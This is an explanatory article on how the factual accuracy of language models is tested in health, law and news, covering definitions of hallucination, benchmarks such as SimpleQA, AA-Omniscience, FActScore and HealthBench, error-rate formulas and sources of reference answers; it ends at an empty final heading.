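# Testing the factual accuracy of language models in health, law and news

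## What does it mean to test a language model for factual accuracy?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. People now ask language models medical, legal and news questions, some through general chatbots such as ChatGPT and some through products sold to doctors or lawyers. Testing a model's factual accuracy means asking it questions under stated conditions and comparing its answers with information the testers have good reason to believe. This comparison is difficult because an answer can be true but unsupported, or repeat its source exactly and still be wrong. Researchers do not agree on which of these failures the word "hallucination" covers.

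### How a model arrives at an answer

Training broadly begins with pretraining, in which the model learns the patterns of language from a very large body of text. In post-training, its developers then adjust it, partly so that it makes fewer false statements. The finished model produces a plausible reply rather than looking facts up in a table. For some kinds of facts a plausible reply is likely to be correct, but for others its plausibility is no evidence that it is true.

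Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that even error-free training text leads to false output. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong straight after pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's own birthday and told to reply only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues attribute the survival of such guesses after post-training to how people grade models. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining.

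Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches the web or a private database for documents that seem relevant, then gives them to the model with the question. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of legal research products, compare this to an open-book exam, because the system can look up the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* in the case record instead of relying on the model's memory. Retrieval can also fail. When they asked the product Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case that a different judge had decided. The plaintiff's surname was Luther, which probably explains the match.

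### Factuality and groundedness

Factuality means that a statement agrees with established facts. Groundedness means that a particular source, such as a supplied document or a cited page, supports the statement. A statement can have either one without the other.

The clearest examples come from law. An answer saying that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is true, but it is unsupported if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 ruling on police questioning. Magesh and colleagues use this as their textbook example. An actual answer from Lexis+ AI about abortion law had the opposite problem, since its source supported it but it was false. The answer linked to a real case that no court had overturned, and relied on that case's description of an older ruling, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

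AI assistants fail in the same two ways when they answer questions about news, and *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives examples of both. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, compiled this guide with the BBC from journalists' reviews of assistants' answers. Microsoft's Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It had accurately cited a 2023 CBC story, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the membership to 32. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave precise figures that appear in neither of the two sources it cited. The figures may well be right, but the journalist who checked them had almost no way to find out.

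In health, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on tracing the sources of medical answers, describes an evaluation called SourceCheckup. It found that sources with working links did not always fully support the statements they were attached to, even when the model used retrieval. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, gives an example of an outdated source. It describes an answer based on guidelines from 2018, which relied on a widely available proxy measure. The answer left out more precise laboratory measurements and did not mention that newer guidelines might use different reasoning. The paper calls such reasoning "merely defensible rather than accurate".

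*When fluency outpaces provenance* lists three questions to ask about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A clickable link answers at most the first. The meaning of "grounded" also varies by field. Computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it sticks to the documents supplied, whatever their quality, while Magesh and colleagues require it to cite law that governs the question.

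### The dispute over "hallucination"

In the broadest common use, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it had the narrower meaning of output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. As chatbots began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to include false statements in general.

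Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, want to undo that last step. They measure hallucination only against what the model had access to, and they recognize two types:

- An *intrinsic* hallucination conflicts with the input, meaning the user's question or a supplied document.
- An *extrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input can neither support nor refute it.

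A factual error is not necessarily an intrinsic or extrinsic hallucination. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer would be false, since Paris had hosted the games, but it would match the model's training data. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks what the document says, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document. Describing the stock of a Hong Kong bookstore that never existed is an extrinsic hallucination.

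They separate hallucination from factuality partly for practical reasons. A model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when it is unsure, but it needs new information to become more factual, for instance through retrieval. They also point out that judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about who that should be.

Other researchers count conflict with real-world facts as hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "factuality hallucination". *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, counts any answer that contradicts verified sources as a hallucination but exempts cautious answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, use a broader definition, under which an unhedged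 statement is a hallucination if a competent expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or merely unverified. The last two definitions exempt hedged statements, but this exemption would not cover most of the wrong answers examined in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of which contained no hedge.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, agree with Bang and colleagues in principle but object that, in practice, outsiders can rarely check what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues address this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most leading models have trained on, but a model may have learned something different from another site. Fan and colleagues instead make the model cite its sources and check those.

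How much hangs on the choice becomes clear if one applies the definitions to a single error, Copilot's answer about NATO.

| Whose definition | What counts as a hallucination | Copilot's outdated NATO answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bang and colleagues | Conflict with the input or the training data | No, it matches the story it retrieved |
| Fan and colleagues | Lack of support in supplied documents or stored knowledge | No, the cited story supports it |
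| EBU | Apparent fabrication that no cited source contains | No, EBU lists it as out-of-date information |
| Magesh and colleagues | A false statement, or a false claim that a source supports one | Yes |
| Norman and colleagues | An unhedged statement that an expert finds incoherent, incorrect or unverified | Yes |

Companies benefit from the same looseness, perhaps deliberately. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, which Magesh and colleagues found to be true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. They point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet that standard.

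Liu and colleagues respond to the disagreement by asking every test to state what it takes as the truth, what information the model had access to, and which source takes priority when two conflict. An answer then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false on those terms. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that a fictional character has no real address. That reply is a hallucination if the test gives priority to the passage, but not if it gives priority to the real world. Liu and colleagues do not say which rule to pick. For someone who wants to know whether a drug is safe or a polling station is open, though, it seems fairly easy to choose the real world, because faithfully copying an old error does the same damage as inventing a new one. The narrower definition is more useful to a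 developer trying to find out why the error occurred.

### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. An audit examines a particular product as users encounter it, following a stated protocol. For their audit, Magesh and colleagues registered their questions in advance, typed them into the companies' web pages and read the replies by hand. The distinction matters because a product may add retrieval, filters and instructions to a model, and a benchmark run on the model alone does not test these additions.

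Both kinds of test need a reference answer, which is the answer or list of required points that testers mark the model's reply against. A one-word reply is simple to mark. A longer reply may be right in one sentence and wrong in the next, so testers often split it into claims, each a single checkable statement. Liu and colleagues give an invented example of a summary stating that a company "exceeded analyst expectations with Q3 revenue of $2.1 billion". This contains two claims, one about revenue, which matches the source article, and one about expectations, which contradicts it.

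When many replies could be acceptable, as with a treatment plan, testers may use a rubric, which is a list of separately scored criteria. An expert can score the reply, or another language model can act as an automatic grader, often with web search. Some tests include false-premise questions, which assume something untrue, and check whether the model corrects it.

A model may also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Counting abstentions as errors encourages guessing, but ignoring them overstates the performance of a model that hardly ever answers. Methods of counting errors differ largely in how they handle abstentions.

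### What SimpleQA measured, and where it stopped being informative

SimpleQA, the best-known general benchmark of recent years, uses questions that are easy to mark. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), with 4,326 short questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, so writers asked "which city" instead of "where". One person wrote the question and reference answer with a supporting link, a second answered it independently, and the question stayed in only if their answers matched. Writers also had to find questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's own models got wrong. An automatic grader marked each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted.

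Wei and colleagues then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. After excluding that person's mistakes and the grader's, they found faults in 2.8% of the questions, such as ambiguous wording or disagreement between reputable sources. They estimated the benchmark's own error rate at about 3%.

In 2024, the best model tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered only 42.7% of the questions correctly. Web search has since raised scores, and Fan and colleagues cite 95.1% for GPT-5 with search. If about 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model would score around 97%, and the remaining gap is too small for the test to be a useful measure of accuracy, which researchers describe by calling the benchmark saturated.

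The saturation applies to models that can search. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on memory alone. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 55.1 out of 100 on the original questions, on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those attempted. It scored about the same (55.6) on a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. The original set needed cleaning because it contained 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and nearly a third of all its answers were dates. SimpleQA was still a sensible way to measure what a model remembers, but its creators said they did not know whether accuracy in short answers carries over to long answers full of facts.

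### Why critical sectors need their own tests

Professional questions break nearly every rule that made SimpleQA easy to mark. For one thing, they are open-ended. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* that leading models have approached or passed 90% on multiple-choice medical exams. But a doctor seeing a patient has no list of options to choose from, and a plan can fail because it leaves something out.

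The right answer also depends on where the question arises. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 patient scenarios, each with one American and one international set of reference criteria, because the guidance differs. Norman and colleagues make the same point about voting in the United States, where each state sets its own rules on registration, identification and early voting. Of the 202 questions that Magesh and colleagues put to legal products, 70 depended on jurisdiction or date. One was whether employers in a particular federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.

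SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time, but medical recommendations change routinely, and models given the new text do not always update their answers fully. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,709 revisions to clinical guidelines and gave models both the old recommendation and the updated evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, recognized the revision in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it completely in only 77.9%, a gap that a test of recognition alone would have missed. Still, 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct, so not every incomplete update was dangerous.

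Errors also differ in how much harm they do. SimpleQA deducts the same credit for every wrong answer, including one about the day a Carrie Underwood album went gold. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outdated cancer stage can change a patient's whole treatment, and a confident rationale based on evidence that used to be valid makes the mistake harder to catch. A wrong date for early voting can keep someone from voting, and courts have disciplined lawyers who filed briefs citing invented cases. Bergamaschi and colleagues grade answers by severity, on a four-point scale that runs from an acceptable plan through minor and moderate deviations to a major one. Deciding where a deviation stops being minor takes clinical judgment, which SimpleQA's question writers didn't need.

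## How is a hallucination rate calculated?

A hallucination rate is the number of errors divided by a total, but researchers use different totals. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the same test, the model answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly. The 72.6% figure is higher because its total excludes the questions that the model got right.

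### Three totals for the same wrong answers

When each question has one short answer, testers can sort the replies into right, wrong and declined. Suppose two models take the same test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and declines 10. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and declines 40.

| Rate | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers over all questions | wrong ÷ (right + wrong + declined) | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% |
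| Wrong answers over attempted answers | wrong ÷ (right + wrong) | 30 ÷ 90 = 33% | 10 ÷ 60 = 17% |
| Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + declined) | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| Accuracy, for comparison | right ÷ (right + wrong + declined) | 60% | 50% |

The rate over all questions is the chance of getting a false answer, so it is the relevant one for someone about to ask a question. Once a person has an answer, the declined questions no longer matter, and the rate over attempted answers is more relevant. The rate over questions not answered correctly is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

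An advantage of measuring restraint separately is that questions a model answers correctly don't affect the result. If the testers add 100 easy questions that both models get right, Model A's rate over all questions falls from 30% to 15%, although its behavior on the hard questions hasn't changed. Its rate over questions not answered correctly stays at 75%.

The drawback of dividing by the number of questions not answered correctly is that this number shrinks as a model learns more. A Model C with 90 right answers, 9 wrong and 1 declined would give fewer false answers than Model B and far more true ones, yet its rate would be 90%, against 20% for Model B. A reader who took that 90% for the chance of being misinformed would overestimate it tenfold, since Model C gives false answers to only 9 of the 100 questions.

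Model B does better than Model A on all three rates, but Model A is more accurate. The choice between them depends on whether Model A's 10 extra right answers are worth its 20 extra wrong ones.

### How AA-Omniscience works

The 72.6% figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs on new models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory, without web search or supplied documents.

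A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the poor ones. It changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020, because several cases fitted the original wording. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depended on a particular page instead of knowledge of the subject. Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard, so error rates on this benchmark are probably higher than a typical user would see. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's wording may favor its own family of models, and that the sources come largely from English-speaking countries.

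Before each question, the model receives an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. An automatic grader then puts the reply into one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the decimal, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as not attempted. If the model replies that it does not know and then mentions some possibilities, the reply can also count as not attempted, even when the right answer is among them, in which case it receives no credit and no penalty.

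From these classes, Jackson and colleagues calculate two main figures besides accuracy:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The index runs from −100, when every answer is wrong, to 100, when every answer is right. Model A would score 30 and Model B 40. A model can score zero by giving equal numbers of right and wrong answers or by declining every question. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined all 6,000 questions would have come fourth. Every model tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

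The table below gives some results on the original version. Most of the 2025 figures come from Jackson and colleagues, and the hallucination rate of Claude 4.1 Opus comes from Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Index |
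|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 67.2% | 24% | 72.6% | 43 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at launch. Fable 5.1's rate is almost three times as high, yet the two models answered nearly the same share of questions wrong. The rates differ because Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and Haiku got 16%. Artificial Analysis changed its grading model between the two tests, which may have shifted the results slightly, but hardly enough to affect this comparison.

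The nine-point rise in hallucination rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could also be mistaken for a serious decline. Fable 5.1 gave about two more wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about two more right ones, so the index stayed level. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 similarly gained 7 points on the index over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a clearer improvement. Its rate at maximum effort was 51%, against 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no offsetting loss of accuracy.

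In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and repaired some that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new set, so results from the two versions aren't comparable. The company now calls the index a net score. In its overall ranking of models, accuracy on this benchmark has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has 5%. Model B would still beat Model A under those weights, because its 55-point advantage in hallucination rate outweighs Model A's 10-point advantage in accuracy.

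Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and an accuracy of 79% in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current results page. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, here 12% out of 21%, or roughly 57%, give or take six points for rounding. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%.

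LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, at 8%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page showed that another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1%. A model with a rate that low rarely guesses wrongly, but it could still know very little.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The index adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues derived a rule that relates any such penalty to how confident a model should be before it answers. They propose instructing the model being tested to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

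Suppose the model has a probability *p* of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is worthwhile if the expected score is greater than zero, the score for declining. Multiplying through by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Expanding both sides and cancelling the *pt* terms leaves *p* > *t*. With this penalty, answering is therefore worthwhile exactly when the model's confidence exceeds the stated threshold.

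With *t* = 0.5 the penalty is 1, as in AA-Omniscience, and with *t* = 0.9 it is 9. For *t* = 0.75 the formula gives 3, but Kalai and colleagues print 2, apparently by mistake. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at use ordinary accuracy scoring, which corresponds to *t* = 0.

The choice of threshold decides which of the two imaginary models wins.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty per wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
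|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 45 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −30 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −210 | −40 |

Model A scores higher than Model B when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than half the credit for a right one, and lower when the penalty is greater. At a threshold of 0.9, both would score higher if they answered no questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version of their index might use a penalty of 0.5, at which the two models tie.

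These scores assume that the models give the same answers whatever the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the test instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can decline more often when the penalty for errors is higher. Testers could then repeat the questions at several thresholds and check whether the model adjusts. If its confidence matches its accuracy, at least 90% of the answers it gives at a threshold of 0.9 should be right. The instructions in AA-Omniscience say that a wrong answer is worse than none, but not how much worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that without a stated threshold, no model can be best in general unless it is always right, because each makes its own trade-off between answering and declining.

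It is much less clear who should set *t*. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the question, application and users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary or even random thresholds, provided the test states them. That seems reasonable for a general leaderboard, but less so for a test of a drug-information tool for nurses, for example, where the testers know who is asking and roughly what can go wrong.

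A simple extension of the rule requires estimates of the benefit *B* of a right answer, the harm *H* of a wrong one, and the harm *S* to the user of a refusal. Answering is then better than declining if the probability *p* that the answer is right is greater than (*H* − *S*)/(*H* + *B*). If *B* is 1, *H* is 9 and *S* is 0, the threshold is 0.9. If *S* is 4 instead, because the user has an urgent problem and nobody else to ask, the threshold drops to 0.5.

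In health, a hospital's medication-safety committee could plausibly make these estimates for a tool its staff use. A public chatbot has no such committee, and the same question about a dose may come from a pharmacist or a worried parent. A law firm whose lawyers check every citation can tolerate a lower threshold than an advice site for people without a lawyer, who may file whatever they receive. For news, an editor could set one threshold for background questions and a much higher one for the location of a polling station, since the assistant can easily refer the user to the election office instead. The developer should not decide alone in any of these sectors, because it gains from a product that seems able to answer every question.

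Testers can avoid much of the problem by publishing how many answers were right, partially right or wrong, and how many questions the model declined to answer. Anyone can then apply a penalty that suits their own use.

### Counting claims, answers or citations

For longer answers, testers use three main rates:

- Wrong claims over all claims = wrong claims ÷ claims checked
- Answers with at least one wrong claim = answers containing an error ÷ all answers
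- False citations over all citations = false citations ÷ citations checked

Suppose a model writes 100 answers of ten claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The rate over claims is 5%. The rate over answers depends on how the errors are spread. It is 20% if they fall in 20 of the answers, but it could be as high as 50% if each error is in a different answer, or as low as 5% if every claim in five answers is wrong. The rate over claims does not show this difference, which matters a great deal to a patient reading one answer.

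The answer-level rate also rises with answer length. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has a 40% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 40 claims has an 87% chance. These figures are only a guide because real errors tend to cluster, but a model that writes longer answers will generally have a higher rate even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

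Kalai and colleagues count a long response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees of error. Artificial Analysis applies a strict version of this rule in Harvey LAB-AA, a test in which models draft legal documents from case files. A single material hallucination, such as content attributed to a source that does not contain it, reduces the task's score to zero, while minor ones do not affect it. This seems right for a document a lawyer might sign, since one invented fact can spoil an otherwise sound draft, but somebody has to decide which hallucinations are material.

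A hallucination rate for citations is hard to define because "false" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a legal memo has ten citations, of which one refers to a case that does not exist and two refer to real cases that do not support the point. The rate is 10% if only invented cases count as false, and 30% if unsupportive ones count too. Answers without citations add nothing to the numerator or the denominator, so a model can also keep its rate low by citing only the most famous cases and making its doubtful statements without citations.

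### Precision, recall and the advantage of saying less

Claim-level counting draws heavily on *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), an early measure of factual accuracy in long answers. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into claims, called "atomic facts", and other annotators checked these against English Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

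A model's FActScore is the share of facts in each biography that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the model wrote. Requests it declined are left out. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, but how the measure works still matters because the same kind of counting is still used.

Subtracting a FActScore from 100 does not give a hallucination rate. Perplexity fell 28.5 points short of a perfect score. About 12 of those points came from unsupported facts and about 16 from irrelevant ones, often text copied from search results. Some of the unsupported facts were not false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of them, they found three annotation errors and five subjective statements, such as a newspaper's praise for an actor that had been copied into the response. The score is closer to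 a measure of whether Wikipedia supports a statement than of whether the statement is true.

The rate also depends on how the results are averaged. Min and colleagues calculate the share of supported facts in each biography and then take the mean, but *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, describes the score as all supported facts divided by all facts generated. Suppose one answer has two claims, both right, and another has 18, of which nine are wrong. Averaging over answers gives an error rate of 25%, while pooling the claims gives 45%, because pooling gives longer answers more weight.

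FActScore measures *precision*, the share of a model's claims that the source supports, but not *recall*, the share of the relevant facts that the model included. Min and colleagues point out that a model can therefore score higher by writing less or by declining to answer more often. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies and InstructGPT less than 1%, which presumably helped ChatGPT's score. Min and colleagues also found that facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning. A model that stopped after the first few sentences, having given the nationality and profession, would therefore score higher even though the facts it stated were no more accurate than before.

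Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a set of prompts called LongFact. An automatic grader named SAFE checks the claims in each answer. Precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of supported and unsupported claims. Recall, capped at 100%, is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, the number of facts the testers think a reader would want. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

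With *K* set at 64, an answer containing 10 claims, all supported, has a precision of 100%, a recall of 16% and a combined score of 27%. An answer with 60 claims, of which 54 are supported, has a precision of 90%, a recall of 84% and a combined score of 87%. The long answer scores much higher despite its lower precision, but in a medical answer the six unsupported claims might matter more than all the additional detail. The result also depends heavily on *K*, and the right value for a biography is unlikely to be right for a question about a drug.

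### Why omissions do not count

LongFact's recall measures how many supported claims an answer contains, not whether they are the ones the reader needed. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks how much ibuprofen to take for a headache. The reply correctly gives the usual dose, the daily maximum and the advice to take it with food, but omits that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

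Every claim in that reply is true, and any citations may be sound. The reply adds no errors to any of the six rates, and if the testers count its claims, it lowers the claim-level rate by adding three correct ones to the total. Three more true sentences about the history of ibuprofen would improve its recall on LongFact. FActScore has the same weakness, and it also assumes that every fact is equally important, so the bleeding risk would count no more than the year the drug went on sale.

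Testers can detect the omission only if they have written down in advance that a good answer must warn about bleeding. They need a reference answer or rubric from someone who knows the subject, and a rule for how many points to deduct when the warning is missing.

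## How are correct answers established for health questions?

People who test language models on health questions take their reference answers from exam keys, clinical guidelines, reviews of research or panels of physicians. All of these sources are wrong or out of date on some questions, and physicians often disagree about whether an answer is good enough. For some newer tests, physicians therefore decide in advance what a good answer must contain and how much harm each omission could cause.

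### Exam keys

Licensing exams are one source of correct answers, since their writers have already settled on one right answer per question. MedQA, a popular benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, rechecked its whole test set while evaluating Google's Med-Gemini models. At least three US physicians answered each question, judged the official answer and noted any missing information.

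Saab and colleagues found 7.4% of the questions unfit for use. About 3.8% lacked something needed to answer them, such as a figure or a lab result, 2.9% probably had the wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. These figures count only faults that all three raters on a committee agreed on. When a majority was enough, they discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

Med-Gemini answered 91.1% of the full test correctly, so there were almost as many unfit questions as mistakes. Removing the unfit questions raised its accuracy only to 91.8%, so most of its mistakes were on sound questions. Unfit questions matter more when comparing models that score within a point or two of each other.

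Some errors in exam answer keys are obvious. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) cites a speech-pathology question whose key names the glossopharyngeal nerve as the one for chewing, when it is the trigeminal. Other apparent errors are harder to classify. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), two practicing clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions without seeing the key. When both disagreed with the key, the researchers could not tell whether the question was too hard, the key was wrong, or clinicians trained in Britain practiced differently from Americans.

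### Guidelines and systematic reviews

A clinical guideline is a set of recommendations that a professional society or health authority writes after assessing the evidence. Guidelines cover the treatment decisions that doctors face. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) collected 6,115 documents from health departments, hospitals and medical societies in many countries and kept 4,792. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the filtering, so a language model helped decide which documents counted as authoritative.

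Answers based on clinical guidelines can become outdated when the guidelines change. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* examined MedGUIDE, a benchmark whose answers come from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network. The network revises its guideline for the main type of liver cancer one to three times a year, and 92.2% of MedGUIDE's questions on that cancer still matched the latest version. It revises the guideline for the most common type of lung cancer four to six times a year, and only 43.8% of those questions still matched. After training on newer cancer guidance, every updated model scored lower on the lung cancer questions than the original model had. A tester relying on the outdated answers would have concluded that the training made the models worse.

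A reference answer may be correct only for a certain time or country, so testers can record both. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) stores each current recommendation with the one it replaced and the original passage for each, so testers can tell whether a wrong answer is outdated or invented. Diagnostic thresholds and approved drugs also vary by country, and Bergamaschi and colleagues warn that models trained mostly on American medical text may default to American practice.

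Even a current, local guideline may not describe the best treatment for a particular patient. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026), a position paper, points out that guidelines set generic professional standards and typically offer no alternative for patients who don't keep to their treatment. A model that suggested a simpler regimen for someone who keeps missing doses could therefore lose marks for good advice.

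A systematic review draws directly on the evidence by gathering all the eligible studies on a narrow question and assessing their quality. It is well suited to checking a claim that a drug reduces strokes, but much less suited to deciding what one patient with three illnesses should do next. A review also covers only studies published before its last search, and many reviews conclude that the evidence is too weak to settle the question. In those cases, the correct answer is that the evidence is inconclusive, but multiple-choice tests seldom give credit for that answer.

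Reviews mostly enter these tests indirectly, through the guidelines that rely on them. *GAPS* (2025) tries to keep this connection visible by generating its marking criteria from guidelines with the help of GRADE, a standard system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. Fan and colleagues check answers, including those to HALLUHARD's medical questions, against the sources that the model cites, so they don't choose an authority in advance.

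### How often physicians agree

When published guidance does not settle what a good answer is, testers ask physicians. HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, includes an unusually large record of how often physicians agree when they grade the same reply. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In each of 29,511 cases, usually two physicians judged whether a reply met a particular criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's creators, who apparently calculated agreement differently, put it at 55% to 75%.

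Much of the 77.5% agreement rate could be due to chance. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here kappa is roughly 0.36.

Differences in how strictly individual physicians marked explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, while more than 80% was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty had no effect. This suggests that testers could reduce disagreement by writing fuller questions, although the gain would be small because these factors explained only about 3% of the variation. Physicians also disagreed in 25.8% of the cases about emergency referrals.

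Reviewers agree more when a test is narrower. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, five reviewers used predefined criteria to mark 300 chatbot replies about nerve pain caused by diabetes. Their agreement on safety, measured by kappa, was 0.874. All the replies concerned a single condition, and the reviewers checked each one for six specific points to assess its consistency with guidelines.

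### Scoring an answer with HealthBench

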